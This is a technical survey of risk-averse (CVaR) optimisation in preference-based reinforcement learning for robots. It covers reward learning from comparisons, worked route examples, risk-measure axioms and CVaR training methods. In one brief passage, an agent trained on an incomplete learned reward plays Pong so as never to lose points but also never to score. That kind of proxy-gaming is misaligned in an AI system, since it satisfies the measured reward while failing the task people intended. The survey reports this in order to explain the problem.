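# Risk-averse optimisation in preference-based reinforcement learning for robots

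## How robots learn from comparisons, and what risk aversion means

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) trains robots and other agents from comparisons of their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the robot does, and the robot learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In PbRL, a person instead watches pairs of short clips of the robot and picks the better clip in each pair. From some hundreds of these choices, a program estimates a reward function that explains them, and the robot then trains on that estimate.

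Preference-based reinforcement learning relies on people often being able to recognise good behaviour that they could not define. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Either task is hard to express as a function of sensor readings, and a rough approximation often yields a robot that scores well but does the wrong thing. Engineers who write such rewards may also have to install extra sensors first. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) mentions accelerometers to detect that a door has opened and thermal cameras to detect pouring.

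Researchers don't all use the terms preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in the same way. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace PbRL to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. They treat RLHF as the broader category because it also includes corrections, ratings and advice. Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024), in *RA-PbRL*, treat RLHF as the kind of PbRL in which people give the comparisons. Their usage is more convenient for robotics because many experiments replace the person with a scripted teacher, a program that knows the true reward and uses it to make the choices.

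*SP3O* (2026) recounts that many methods before 2017 worked only under narrow conditions, such as a finite set of states and actions or a robot whose dynamics the program already knew. Christiano and colleagues used deep neural networks for both the robot's behaviour and the estimated reward, and their version spread. On eight simulated robotics tasks, robots trained with 700 answers from a person performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to give.

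### The training loop

A policy is the robot's rule for acting. Given the current state (joint angles, positions, whatever the robot senses), it gives a probability for each possible action. When the policy runs from start to finish, the resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and a short piece of it is a segment. The return of a trajectory is its total reward:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)$$

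Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma=1$ the return is a plain sum. In PbRL the true $r$ is unknown, so a reward model $\hat r$, usually a neural network, is used instead. It maps a state and an action to a number.

Training begins with a policy whose movements are close to random, which gives a person little basis for preferring one clip over another. Lee and colleagues therefore let the robot explore first, with an artificial reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. A program then cuts pairs of clips from the robot's experience and shows them to a person. In the 2017 experiments, a clip lasted one to two seconds, and a contractor typically answered in three to five seconds. The contractor could prefer one clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them, in which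 case the program discarded the pair.

Comparing pairs takes a person's time, so it matters which pairs the person sees. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models (an ensemble) on different samples of the answers, and picked the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it made performance worse.

The program next fits the reward model to all the answers so far, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the model's rewards. The reward model changes whenever new answers come in, so the rewards stored with the robot's older experience become outdated. Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, which is robust to these changes but wastes the older data. PEBBLE relabels every stored step each time the reward model changes, so the robot can keep learning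 from all its stored experience.

The loop then repeats, with the improved policy supplying the next clips. Without this repetition, the policy can learn the wrong behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the ball going back and forth indefinitely. The policy had maximised a reward model that captured only part of the true reward.

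### From choices to a reward, and from the reward to a policy

To fit the reward model, one has to assume something about how people's choices depend on reward. The prevalent assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that a person prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^2$ a logistic function of the difference between their returns:

$$\hat P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{\exp\hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp\hat R(\sigma^1)+\exp\hat R(\sigma^2)}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\hat R(\sigma^2)-\hat R(\sigma^1)\big)}$$

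When two returns are equal, each option has a one-half chance of being preferred. If one return is higher by 1, the chance that its option is preferred rises to 73%. A difference of 2 raises it to 88%, and a difference of 5 to more than 99%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the gap in points between two players predicting who wins. The formula depends only on the difference between the returns, so adding the same amount to both does not change the chance, and the zero point of the learned reward is arbitrary.

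The program then looks for the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable. In practice it minimises the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal L(\hat r)=-\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)}\Big(\mu_1\log\hat P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)+\mu_2\log\hat P(\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1)\Big)$$

The label $\mu$ records the answer: $\mu_1=1$ and $\mu_2=0$ if the person chose $\sigma^1$, the reverse if they chose $\sigma^2$, and one half each for a tie. If the model gives a clip an 88% chance of being chosen, the comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss when the person chooses that clip and about 2.13 when they choose the other, so confident mistakes affect the fit most. Sometimes the person, not the model, will be wrong. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one answer in ten is random, since people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the better clip is obvious.

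Once the reward model exists, the policy has its own objective, the expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}\big(\hat R(\tau)\big)$$

This is the average return over all the trajectories that policy $\pi$ might produce, each weighted by its probability. The algorithm inside PEBBLE adds a bonus for varied actions to keep the robot exploring, but it still maximises an average.

Researchers still use this approach. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train simulated robots with the same formula and loss. Their innovation is to transfer preferences from old tasks so that nobody has to label the new one. A newer family of methods, mentioned in *OHP-RL* (2026), drops the reward model and optimises the policy directly from the comparisons.

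The Bradley-Terry formula describes how a person judges two clips after both have ended, while the expected return ranks policies before anyone knows how a run will end. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the program fits the reward to predict comparisons but then uses it to train a robot, and they warn that this mismatch can lead to worse policies. It matters for risk that the average in the expected return comes from the standard reinforcement learning algorithm and that no person in the loop asked for it.

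### A short route and a long one

Suppose a robot carries parts across a workshop and can go two ways. The short route usually returns 10, but with probability 0.02 the robot hits something, and the return is then −50. The long route always returns 8. The averages are

$$0.98\times 10+0.02\times(-50)=8.8\qquad\text{and}\qquad 8$$

A risk-neutral robot maximises the average return regardless of its spread, so it takes the short route. It would stop doing so if the collision rate rose above one in thirty, or if the value assigned to a collision fell below −90.

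A robot that is risk-averse in the useful sense gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would give them, but still takes other outcomes into account. This approach lies between two rules that Majumdar and Pavone (2017) consider equally unsatisfactory in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*. The first rule judges each choice by its average outcome, and they ask whether a passenger would be content to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average. The second judges each choice by its worst possible outcome, which would stop the car from driving at all because any trip could end in a crash.

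The most common way to do this is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). At level $\alpha$, CVaR is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u(R)\,du$$

where $q_u(R)$ is the $u$-quantile, the lowest return that at least a fraction $u$ of runs do not exceed. For the short route at level 0.05, imagine a hundred typical runs in order from worst to best. The worst five are two collisions and three ordinary trips, so the CVaR is

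$$\frac{2\times(-50)+3\times 10}{5}=-14$$

The long route's outcome never varies, so its CVaR is 8 at every level. A robot that maximises CVaR at level 0.05 therefore compares −14 with 8 and takes the long route.

When many runs share the same outcome, CVaR should include only as many of the runs at the quantile as it needs to fill the fraction $\alpha$. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) define it this way in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, and for the short route their definition gives −14. Averaging every run at or below the 5% quantile would instead give 8.8, the plain mean, because that quantile is 10 and no run is above 10. This would again hide the collisions. Acerbi and Tasche write for finance, where the usual name is expected shortfall and the sign is reversed, so that a large positive number means a large loss. They also show that expected shortfall and CVaR are the same quantity.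 Some authors count the level from the other end and write 0.95 where Acerbi and Tasche write 0.05.

A smaller level $\alpha$ makes the robot more cautious. For $\alpha$ from 0.02 to 1, the CVaR of the short route is $10-1.2/\alpha$.

| Level α | CVaR, short route | CVaR, long route | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the plain mean) | 8.8 | 8 | short |
| 0.6 | 8 | 8 | either |
| 0.25 | 5.2 | 8 | long |
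| 0.05 | −14 | 8 | long |
| 0.02 or less | −50 | 8 | long |

The switch to the long route comes at 0.6. Even mild risk aversion is enough in this example because the long route has only a small disadvantage. Finding the policy with the best CVaR when a robot must make thousands of decisions instead of one is a separate problem.

One objection is that risk-averse optimisation is unnecessary, because a designer who thinks collisions are worse than −50 suggests can lower the number. At −100 the short route averages 7.8, so even a risk-neutral robot takes the long one. Majumdar and Pavone reply that this soon turns into "cost function hacking", and that a carelessly reshaped cost can make a robot behave irrationally. But expected utility theory supports the objection. Under that theory, the numbers are meant to capture a person's whole attitude to the outcomes, including risk, so maximising their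 average is correct. Majumdar and Pavone point to experiments that the theory fails to fit, in which people avoid gambles with unknown odds, but evidence about how people choose doesn't quite settle how a robot should.

The objection applies differently in PbRL, because no engineer sets the −50. The value comes from fitting a reward to people's comparisons, so anyone who wants it lower has to change it through those comparisons.

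### Chance in the world and doubt about the reward

The robot in the example faces outcome uncertainty, meaning that it could take the short route twice in the same way and crash only once. The technical literature calls this aleatoric uncertainty, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes it as variability that comes from inherently random effects. Collecting more comparisons from people would not remove it, so even after a million comparisons the robot would still collide on two trips in a hundred.

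A robot trained from comparisons has a further problem, because it is not given the value of a collision. Its reward model estimates that value from a limited number of fallible answers, perhaps very few of them about collisions. The model might estimate −50 when the person would say −20 or −500. This is reward uncertainty, a form of epistemic uncertainty, and more comparisons can reduce it.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not sharp. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that neither term has a precise definition, and that even the roll of a die, the usual example of pure chance, is a physical process. In the workshop example, a better sensor might let the robot see the obstacle coming, and some of the 2% would turn out to have been ignorance. The distinction is still useful for a robot with given sensors, because the remedies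 differ. Being cautious about collisions requires a different objective or route, whereas uncertainty about how bad a collision is can be handled by asking more questions or choosing a policy that does well under several plausible answers. CVaR can be used in either case, so it is easy to lose track of which kind of uncertainty a given method is averaging over.

The 2017 version of the loop roughly measured reward uncertainty through disagreement within the ensemble, which it used to choose the clips the person saw next. To train the policy, the program averaged the ensemble into a single reward, so the disagreement had no further effect.

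In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the outcome most like a collision was a fall. The standard simulated tasks end the run when the robot falls over, which would have revealed part of the goal, so they replaced the ending with a penalty that the robot had to learn about and that counted as one more term in the return. They reported average reward and noted that training on learned rewards was less stable and more variable than training on the true reward, with a comparable mean. Average reward does not measure outcome uncertainty, since a fast robot that sometimes falls can have the same average as a slower one that never does.

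Zhao and colleagues hold that most work in both PbRL and RLHF is still risk-neutral, optimising the mean return. Without a separate safety limit added from outside, the workshop robot could end up on the long route in two ways. On the scale where the two routes return 10 and 8, the comparisons could lead the reward model to score a collision below −90, which would give the long route the higher mean return. Or policy training could weight bad outcomes more heavily than their probability warrants.

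## Risk-averse control when the reward is known

Research on risk-averse control is older than preference-based learning, and most of it assumes that an engineer has written the reward. A robot trained from comparisons could use the same methods once it has a reward model.

### Harm that later success cannot repay

A robot that works near people has to avoid injuring them. It should also avoid wrecking itself or its surroundings, and keep out of states it can't get back from, such as the bottom of a stairwell or a spot far from the charger with a flat battery. The average return is a poor guide to these outcomes because ordinary successes can outweigh a serious failure. In the workshop example, the short route gains 2 points over the long one on each clean trip and loses 58 on each collision. If one trip in fifty ends in a collision, the short route gains 98 points on the other forty-nine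 and loses 58 on that one, so it still has the higher average. That trade-off is reasonable if the collision only scratches a bumper, but not if it breaks someone's hand, because the minutes saved on the other trips don't make up for the injury.

Repeated trips make this worse. At 2% per trip, the chance of at least one collision in a hundred trips is $1-0.98^{100}$, or 87%, so if the first collision destroys the robot, only 13% of robots would last that long. The average of 8.8 would then apply to a large fleet making one trip each, but few individual robots would keep collecting it over many trips.

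The reference safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), deals with the robot as a machine. It covers risk assessment and lists safety functions, including emergency stops, speed-limit monitoring, and limits on stopping time and distance. For work alongside people, it includes speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops as someone approaches, and power and force limiting, which restricts how hard the robot can press on a person's body. The new edition also divides robots into two classes and adds a test of the maximum force that a Class I robot can exert. Because these functions are stops and limits rather than terms in a reward, faster work does not offset a breach of them.

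The standard applies to workplaces that exclude the public. It does not cover medical robots, service robots that the public can approach, or household products, so a home robot trained on its owner's comparisons would fall outside it. ISO also avoids the term "collaborative robot" because, in its view, only a complete application can be collaborative. The same arm can hold a sponge or a blade. A second part of the standard covers the integration of applications and robot cells. A newly trained policy changes what the arm does, so approval of the bare arm would not establish whether the policy is safe.

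### Five ways to write the demand

To make a learning program respect such limits, an engineer has to express them mathematically. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, describe three levels of safety: the program can encourage safety, ensure it with a given probability, or guarantee it. They write each limit as a function $c_t$ of what happens at step $t$, where $c_t$ is positive when the robot breaks the limit.

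The simplest way to encourage safety is to subtract a penalty, a multiple of the cost, from the reward and maximise the average of the result. This permits any amount of harm if the robot gains enough speed to offset it.

A limit on expected cost ends that exchange. The program still maximises return, but only among policies that satisfy

$$\mathbb E\Big(\sum_t c_t\Big)\le d$$

where the designer chooses $d$. A policy over the limit is unacceptable however fast it works. The cost itself remains an average, though, so a 2% chance of a collision that costs 50 counts the same as a certain scrape that costs 1.

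A limit on the probability of failure requires $\Pr(c_t\le 0)\ge p$. Majumdar and Pavone consider this suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but it ignores how far the cost exceeds the threshold, so a bruise and a crushed hand are equally acceptable if they are equally rare. The limit can apply to each step or to the whole run. Brunke and colleagues apply it to each step, but a robot that stays safe with probability 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps completes the run safely only 37% of the time if the failures are independent.

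CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, so it takes severity into account. It can serve as the objective or replace the expected cost in a constraint. It weights a bad outcome by up to $1/\alpha$ times its probability, which is 20 times at level 0.05, but it still permits a harm that is rare enough.

The strictest requirement is that $c_t\le 0$ at every step, whatever happens. Control engineers can guarantee this for some robots. In one approach, a program plans a path, tightens the safety limits around it, and uses a stabilising controller to keep the robot inside a "tube" around the plan under every disturbance up to a stated size. Brunke and colleagues stress that such guarantees depend entirely on the assumptions in the problem statement. In this approach, the guarantee no longer holds if a disturbance exceeds the stated size.

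The workshop example shows how much these demands differ. Suppose the collision rate on the short route can vary, but the returns stay the same: 10 for a trip without a collision, −50 for a collision, and 8 for the long route.

| Demand | Highest collision rate at which the robot may take the short route | What the demand ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward (mean return) | 1 in 30 | How the harm is spread |
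| Expected cost at most 0.01, with a collision costing 1 | 1 in 100 | Whether the cost comes from many small harms or a few large ones |
| No collision with probability at least 0.99 | 1 in 100 | How bad a collision is |
| CVaR of the return at level 0.05 | 1 in 600 | Differences among the best outcomes |
| Worst case | 0 | How unlikely a collision is |

The limits on expected cost and on probability coincide here only because a trip has at most one collision and every collision costs the same. Brunke and colleagues note that designers often mix the levels, for instance with hard limits on the motors and softer ones on the robot's position. Planning for the worst case is reasonable when the worst outcome is mild and the disturbances are small, as when an arm tracks a set path.

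### Axioms for a measure of risk

Majumdar and Pavone look for principles that would narrow the choice of risk measure. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot might incur. A risk measure $\rho$ turns the uncertain cost $Z$ into the size of the deposit. Because $Z$ is a cost rather than a return, high values are bad. They propose six axioms that any sensible deposit rule should satisfy.

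| Axiom | Requirement | Common measures that fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If $Z\le Z'$ in every outcome, then $\rho(Z)\le\rho(Z')$ | Mean-variance |
| Translation invariance | $\rho(Z+c)=\rho(Z)+c$ for a fixed cost $c$ | None of these |
| Positive homogeneity | $\rho(\beta Z)=\beta\rho(Z)$ for $\beta\ge 0$ | Mean-variance, entropic risk |
| Subadditivity | $\rho(Z+Z')\le\rho(Z)+\rho(Z')$ | Mean-variance, entropic risk, value at risk |
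| Comonotone additivity | $\rho(Z+Z')=\rho(Z)+\rho(Z')$ if the two costs rise and fall together | Mean-variance, entropic risk, semi-deviation |
| Law invariance | Costs with the same distribution have the same risk | None of these |

The mean-variance objective, which roboticists use widely, adds a multiple of the variance to the average cost. Majumdar and Pavone give an example with four equally likely disturbances, under which one controller costs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another costs 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller never costs more than the second, but with a multiplier of 1 it scores 3.75 and the second scores 3.4375. The robot therefore picks the second, which wastes money under the mildest disturbance. This happens because variance penalises unexpectedly low costs as well as high ones. Majumdar and Pavone say mean-variance satisfies only law invariance, but it also satisfies translation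 invariance, because adding a fixed cost raises the mean by that amount and does not change the variance.

Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile, the smallest cost that the robot exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$. In their second example, one plan costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the alternative costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At level 0.3, the VaR is 2 for the first plan and 1.99 for the alternative, so a robot that minimises VaR chooses the alternative despite its one-in-five chance of a ten-billion loss. CVaR at the same level is about 2.7 for the first plan and 6.7 billion for the alternative. A limit on the probability of failure also ignores how large the unlikely losses are, because requiring that the cost exceed zero with probability at most $\alpha$ is the same as requiring a VaR of zero or less.

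Entropic risk averages the exponential of the cost and then takes a logarithm. It satisfies monotonicity, but doubling every cost can more than double the risk, so the robot's caution depends on the unit. This matters for learned rewards, which have no natural units. CVaR satisfies both translation invariance and positive homogeneity, so shifting or rescaling every return doesn't change how it ranks policies. Comparisons can't determine the zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward, but this doesn't affect CVaR's ranking if all runs have the same length. If the lengths differ, adding a constant to the reward at every step would favour either long or short runs.

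The expected cost and the worst case both satisfy all six axioms, so the axioms leave open how cautious a robot should be. Every weighted average of CVaRs at different levels also satisfies them, and Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem from finance showing that no other measure does. Every measure that satisfies the axioms can therefore be built from CVaRs, but someone still has to choose the level.

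There are also reasons to doubt the axioms. Majumdar and Pavone assume that all costs are in money, which makes the deposit meaningful and positive homogeneity natural. For injuries, this leaves the hardest judgement to whoever sets the price. They also question the two axioms about adding costs. Two robots can back each other up, so running both may reduce the total risk. A humanoid that has to keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target can't do one without the other, so it is unclear what comparing the two risks separately would mean.

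### Learning from the worst runs

Once an engineer has chosen CVaR of the whole-run return, known as static CVaR, the robot needs a way to improve it. The most direct method is a policy gradient. The program runs the current policy $N$ times, sorts the runs by return, and changes the policy using the worst fraction $\alpha$. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, give the standard estimate:

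$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\approx\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R(\tau_i)\le\hat q_\alpha}\big(R(\tau_i)-\hat q_\alpha\big)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\hat q_\alpha$ for the $\alpha$-quantile of the sampled returns. Moving $\theta$ in the direction of the inner sum makes the actions in run $i$ more likely. The bracket in front of the sum is zero or negative, so the update makes actions less likely in runs whose returns fall below the quantile, in proportion to the shortfall.

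At level 0.05, at most 50 runs in 1,000 carry any signal if their returns differ. The other 950 take just as much effort to collect. Since they include all the best runs, the program can find an excellent way of doing the task and learn nothing from it. Researchers call this problem blindness to success.

Even more runs can be wasted on the short route. A thousand runs contain about 20 collisions, and the other 30 runs in the worst 5% are ordinary trips that return exactly the quantile, 10. The brackets for these trips are zero, so only the collisions contribute to the gradient estimate. Luo and Delage use batches of 20 runs in their experiments. At that size, two batches in three contain no collision, so every return in them is 10 and the estimated gradient is zero. A real robot would also have to collide with something to learn anything from this estimate, which is a good reason to do this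 training in simulation.

Luo and Delage review several fixes. Greenberg and colleagues' 2022 method samples risky situations more often than they naturally occur, but it needs some control over the environment's randomness, which is possible in a simulator but not on a real street. Return capping, which Mead and colleagues introduced in 2025, lowers any return above a cap to the cap itself, so that every run can contribute to learning. The right cap is the $\alpha$-quantile of returns under the policy with the best CVaR, which is normally unknown in advance.

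Luo and Delage's own method adds a critic that learns quantiles of the return. An ordinary critic is a network that predicts the average return from each state, which gives a baseline for judging whether an action turned out better than expected. A quantile critic predicts a range of quantiles, each learned with an asymmetric loss. At level 0.05, the loss penalises an overestimate 19 times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so the prediction settles where 5% of the returns fall below it. The critic learns from every run, including the successful ones.

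The critic helps because CVaR is, by definition, the average of the quantiles $q_u$ for $u$ from 0 to $\alpha$. Luo and Delage therefore mix the usual CVaR gradient with a gradient for those quantiles. Both gradients have the same goal in principle, but the second uses far more data. Luo and Delage can reduce the second gradient's weight during training, leaving only the usual CVaR gradient at the end.

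They tested the method on three simulated tasks with 10 random seeds each. In a maze, the shortest path crosses a square whose reward averages −1, like any other step, but has a standard deviation of 30. The plain CVaR gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy at level 0.1 because the worst returns during exploration were all alike, which made the gradient vanish. Return capping, given the correct cap, reached high returns but on some seeds did not settle on the long, safe path. The combined method settled on that path quickly and stably. In a lunar landing task with noisy rewards on the right half of the ground, the combined method was the only one whose rate of landing on the left approached 100%. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the plain gradient also avoided the noisy region, but more slowly.

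These are fair tests of whether a program can avoid variable rewards, but they are less representative of accidents because the noise is symmetric, with large bonuses as common as large losses, and occurs often enough to show up in a small batch. Luo and Delage left out walking robots such as the simulated Ant because policies could score well while wandering near the start, which made risk aversion hard to recognise. They have not proved that the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point.

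A quantile can be hard to estimate even in a small problem. Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, study robots and other agents that maximise a single quantile while still learning how the world responds to their actions. On the short route, the 5% quantile is 10 and the collision rate is 2%, which is three percentage points below the level where the quantile would change. If the true rate were 4.9%, an error of 0.2 points could change the estimated quantile from 10 to −50. Their algorithm makes the objective more stable by averaging the quantiles just below the target. If the average covered all the quantiles from zero up to the target, it would be CVaR.

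They prove that the algorithm's regret, its accumulated shortfall against the best policy, grows at most with the square root of the number of episodes. They also prove that for some problems no algorithm can avoid a regret inversely proportional to the smallest such margin. Even with a fixed policy and known dynamics, computing the quantile exactly is PP-hard, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP. These results apply to finite problems, and a robot arm with continuous joint angles is unlikely to be easier.

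Errors in the quantile also carry over into estimates of CVaR. *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning* (Wu, Lei and Huang, 2026) applies CVaR at each step and shows that, at level 0.2, an error in this threshold can be multiplied by four in the learning target. By the same formula, the factor at level 0.05 would be 19. Better scheduling of the updates reduced the average inconsistency in the value estimates by about 85% over 20 seeds, but this was in a Bitcoin trading task, not on a robot.

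### Why the robot has to remember its score

The standard shortcut in reinforcement learning is the Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_a\,\mathbb E\big(r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')\big)$$

The value of a state $s$ is the immediate reward plus the value of the next state $s'$, averaged over the possible next states, under the best available action. A program can therefore solve a long task one step at a time, and the best action depends only on the robot's current state. This works because averaging the averages from each next state gives the average over all runs. Static CVaR has no such equation on the ordinary state. The worst 5% of all runs might include every run that passed through an unlucky state and none that passed through a lucky one, so the program can't take the worst 5% at each state and combine them.

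Suppose that the workshop robot must cross a loading bay before it reaches the same fork, and that in one run out of a hundred it jams its wheels there and loses 100 points. To maximise CVaR at level 0.05 over the whole run, it should take the long route after a clean crossing and the short route after a jam. Jammed runs are among the worst 5% whichever route the robot takes. CVaR averages the returns of those worst runs, so after a jam the short route's mean of 8.8 is better than the long route's 8. After a clean crossing, the long route keeps collisions out of the worst 5%. This policy has a CVaR of −11.84, compared with −12 for always taking the long route and −34 for always taking the short one.

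The robot needs some memory of its score to follow the best policy. Luo and Delage consider only policies that depend on the current state, which would lose just 0.16 points in this example. It is more worrying that, after a bad start, the robot becomes risk-neutral and accepts a 2% chance of hitting somebody. This happens partly because lost time and collisions are added into a single return. A separate limit on collisions would still apply after a jam.

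Majumdar and Pavone regard related reversals as irrational. In one of their examples, a plan looks unacceptable at the start even though it is certain to look acceptable at the next step. They favour reapplying the risk measure at every step, as nested measures do. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) prefer the static version because it directly measures the tail of the total return and because nested policies are often overcautious.

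Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 how to recover a Bellman equation for static CVaR. They started from another way to write it:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_y\Big(y-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big(\max(y-R,\,0)\big)\Big)$$

Here $y$ is a target return, and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. For the original short route at level 0.05, a target of 10 gives the CVaR, $10-20\times0.02\times60=-14$, and any other target gives a lower value. Once the target is fixed, the robot only has to minimise the average shortfall. A Bellman equation can handle this if the state also includes the amount still needed to reach the target. The program solves the task for every possible target and then picks the best one.

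In the loading-bay example, the best target is 8. After a clean crossing, the robot needs 8 more points, and the long route gives exactly 8. After a jam, it needs 108, far more than any route gives, so the route with the best average has the smallest average shortfall.

As Muni and colleagues explain, this construction is elegant but awkward to learn from. The robot receives its only reward at the end, when the program measures the shortfall, so after a long run it is hard to tell which actions helped. If the task has no fixed end, the equation has no reward term, and value estimates that are kept bounded, as they usually are in practice, converge to zero everywhere.

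Their remedy is to pay the robot at each step for the change in the shortfall. If $z$ is the score so far minus the target, and $[x]_-=\max(-x,0)$ is the size of a negative number, then the new reward is

$$\tilde r(s,z,a)=[z]_- -[\,r(s,a)+z\,]_-$$

A robot that needs 8 points and earns 3 receives a reward of 3. Once it reaches its target, it receives nothing for further gains but is penalised for any loss that takes it back below the target. Muni and colleagues prove that this reward leads to the same optimal policies and that repeated updates converge from any bounded starting estimate. They compute the solution by dividing $z$ into a grid. The error bound shrinks with a finer grid and grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, so more caution requires more computation for the same accuracy.

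Muni and colleagues tested two algorithms on a small grid world in which a robot loses 1 point per step and 10 for entering a crater, and sometimes moves in a direction it did not choose. With 5,000 values of $z$ and 10 seeds, one training run produced policies for every level from 0.01 to 1. As the level fell, the robot entered fewer craters, and between 0.6 and 0.5 it began to take a longer, safer route instead of a short corridor. The two algorithms agreed closely except around this switch. Because the return was discounted, entering a crater late in the run reduced it less than entering one early. Such discounting would be hard to justify if the robot risked hitting a person instead of entering a crater. Nobody has yet shown the method working with neural networks on a continuous robot task, which they leave to future work.

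Another approach adds the current risk level to the state instead of the score, which seems more practical because the level always lies between 0 and 1, whereas a score can be any number. Chow and colleagues built an algorithm on this approach in 2015, and others extended it. In 2023, Hau and colleagues found counterexamples for which the algorithm returns the wrong policy. Godbout and Durand (2025) explain the failure in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*.

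The approach treats CVaR as the average return under the most damaging reweighting of outcomes, where no outcome's probability can grow by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. At each step, the program picks a damaging reweighting of the next states and adjusts the risk level in each state to match. The robot's next action depends on that level, so changing the weights also changes what the robot does, whereas true CVaR reweights the runs of a fixed policy. Godbout and Durand prove that the computed value is never lower than the policy's true CVaR and may be higher, so the robot can look safer than it is.

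They also construct a task in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every initial risk level, and advise training a separate policy for each level. Muni and colleagues train only once, which is consistent with this result because their method tracks the score and uses a different starting target for each level.

### A reward whose low values are right

In each of these experiments, the researchers wrote the danger into the reward. Muni and colleagues set the crater's penalty at 10 points, so the algorithm did not have to learn whether craters were bad. CVaR directs nearly all of the learning to the outcomes with the lowest scores, so the method depends on those scores far more than on the rest.

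The dependence varies with the kind of error. On the short route at level 0.05, a robot that maximises CVaR takes the long route for any collision value below 5, whereas a robot that maximises the mean does so only for a value below −90. If a reward model put a collision at −20 when people would say −500, the risk-averse robot would still choose correctly. But if the model scored a collision at 9, perhaps because the robot reached its goal quickly and the comparisons contained no crashes, the CVaR of the short route would be 9.6 and the robot would take it. Lowering the level to its limit would not help, because the worst case on the short route would still score 9, against 8 for the long route. Scoring harmless behaviour too low also does harm. If the model gave a harmless pause a score of −200, the policy gradient would select the runs with that pause and train the robot to avoid it, while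 collisions at −50 would have less influence on the policy.

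## Where the standard method loses information about risk

A reward learned from comparisons rarely has accurate low values, because the comparisons contain little information about how bad an accident is and the reward model recovers only part of it. Most methods then train the policy to maximise an average of this learned reward.

### What current methods maximise

The claim by Zhao and colleagues that most preference-based methods optimise the mean is fairly easy to check, because researchers normally write their objective down. PEBBLE fits the claim, since it maximises expected return. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, drop the reward model but keep the goal. They assume that the person has some reward function $r$ in mind, and look for the policy that maximises

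$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big(\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big)$$

The second term is a bonus for varied actions, like the one in PEBBLE, and $\lambda$ sets its size. Under the best policy for this objective, the log-probability of an action is proportional to its advantage, which is the action's long-run value minus the value of the state. Hejna and colleagues therefore put the policy into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward and fit it directly to the comparisons. On simulated manipulation tasks, their method matched earlier ones and ran 1.6 times as fast.

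Researchers have since applied similar methods to vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, maximise

$$\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}\big(r(\tau)\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a penalty that grows as the policy departs from the one it started as, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A program ranks the robot's runs by task success, by how probable the policy finds its own actions, and by cost functions that a language model writes. When those costs emphasised safety, the collision rate fell by 37%, so maximising an average can certainly reduce accidents.

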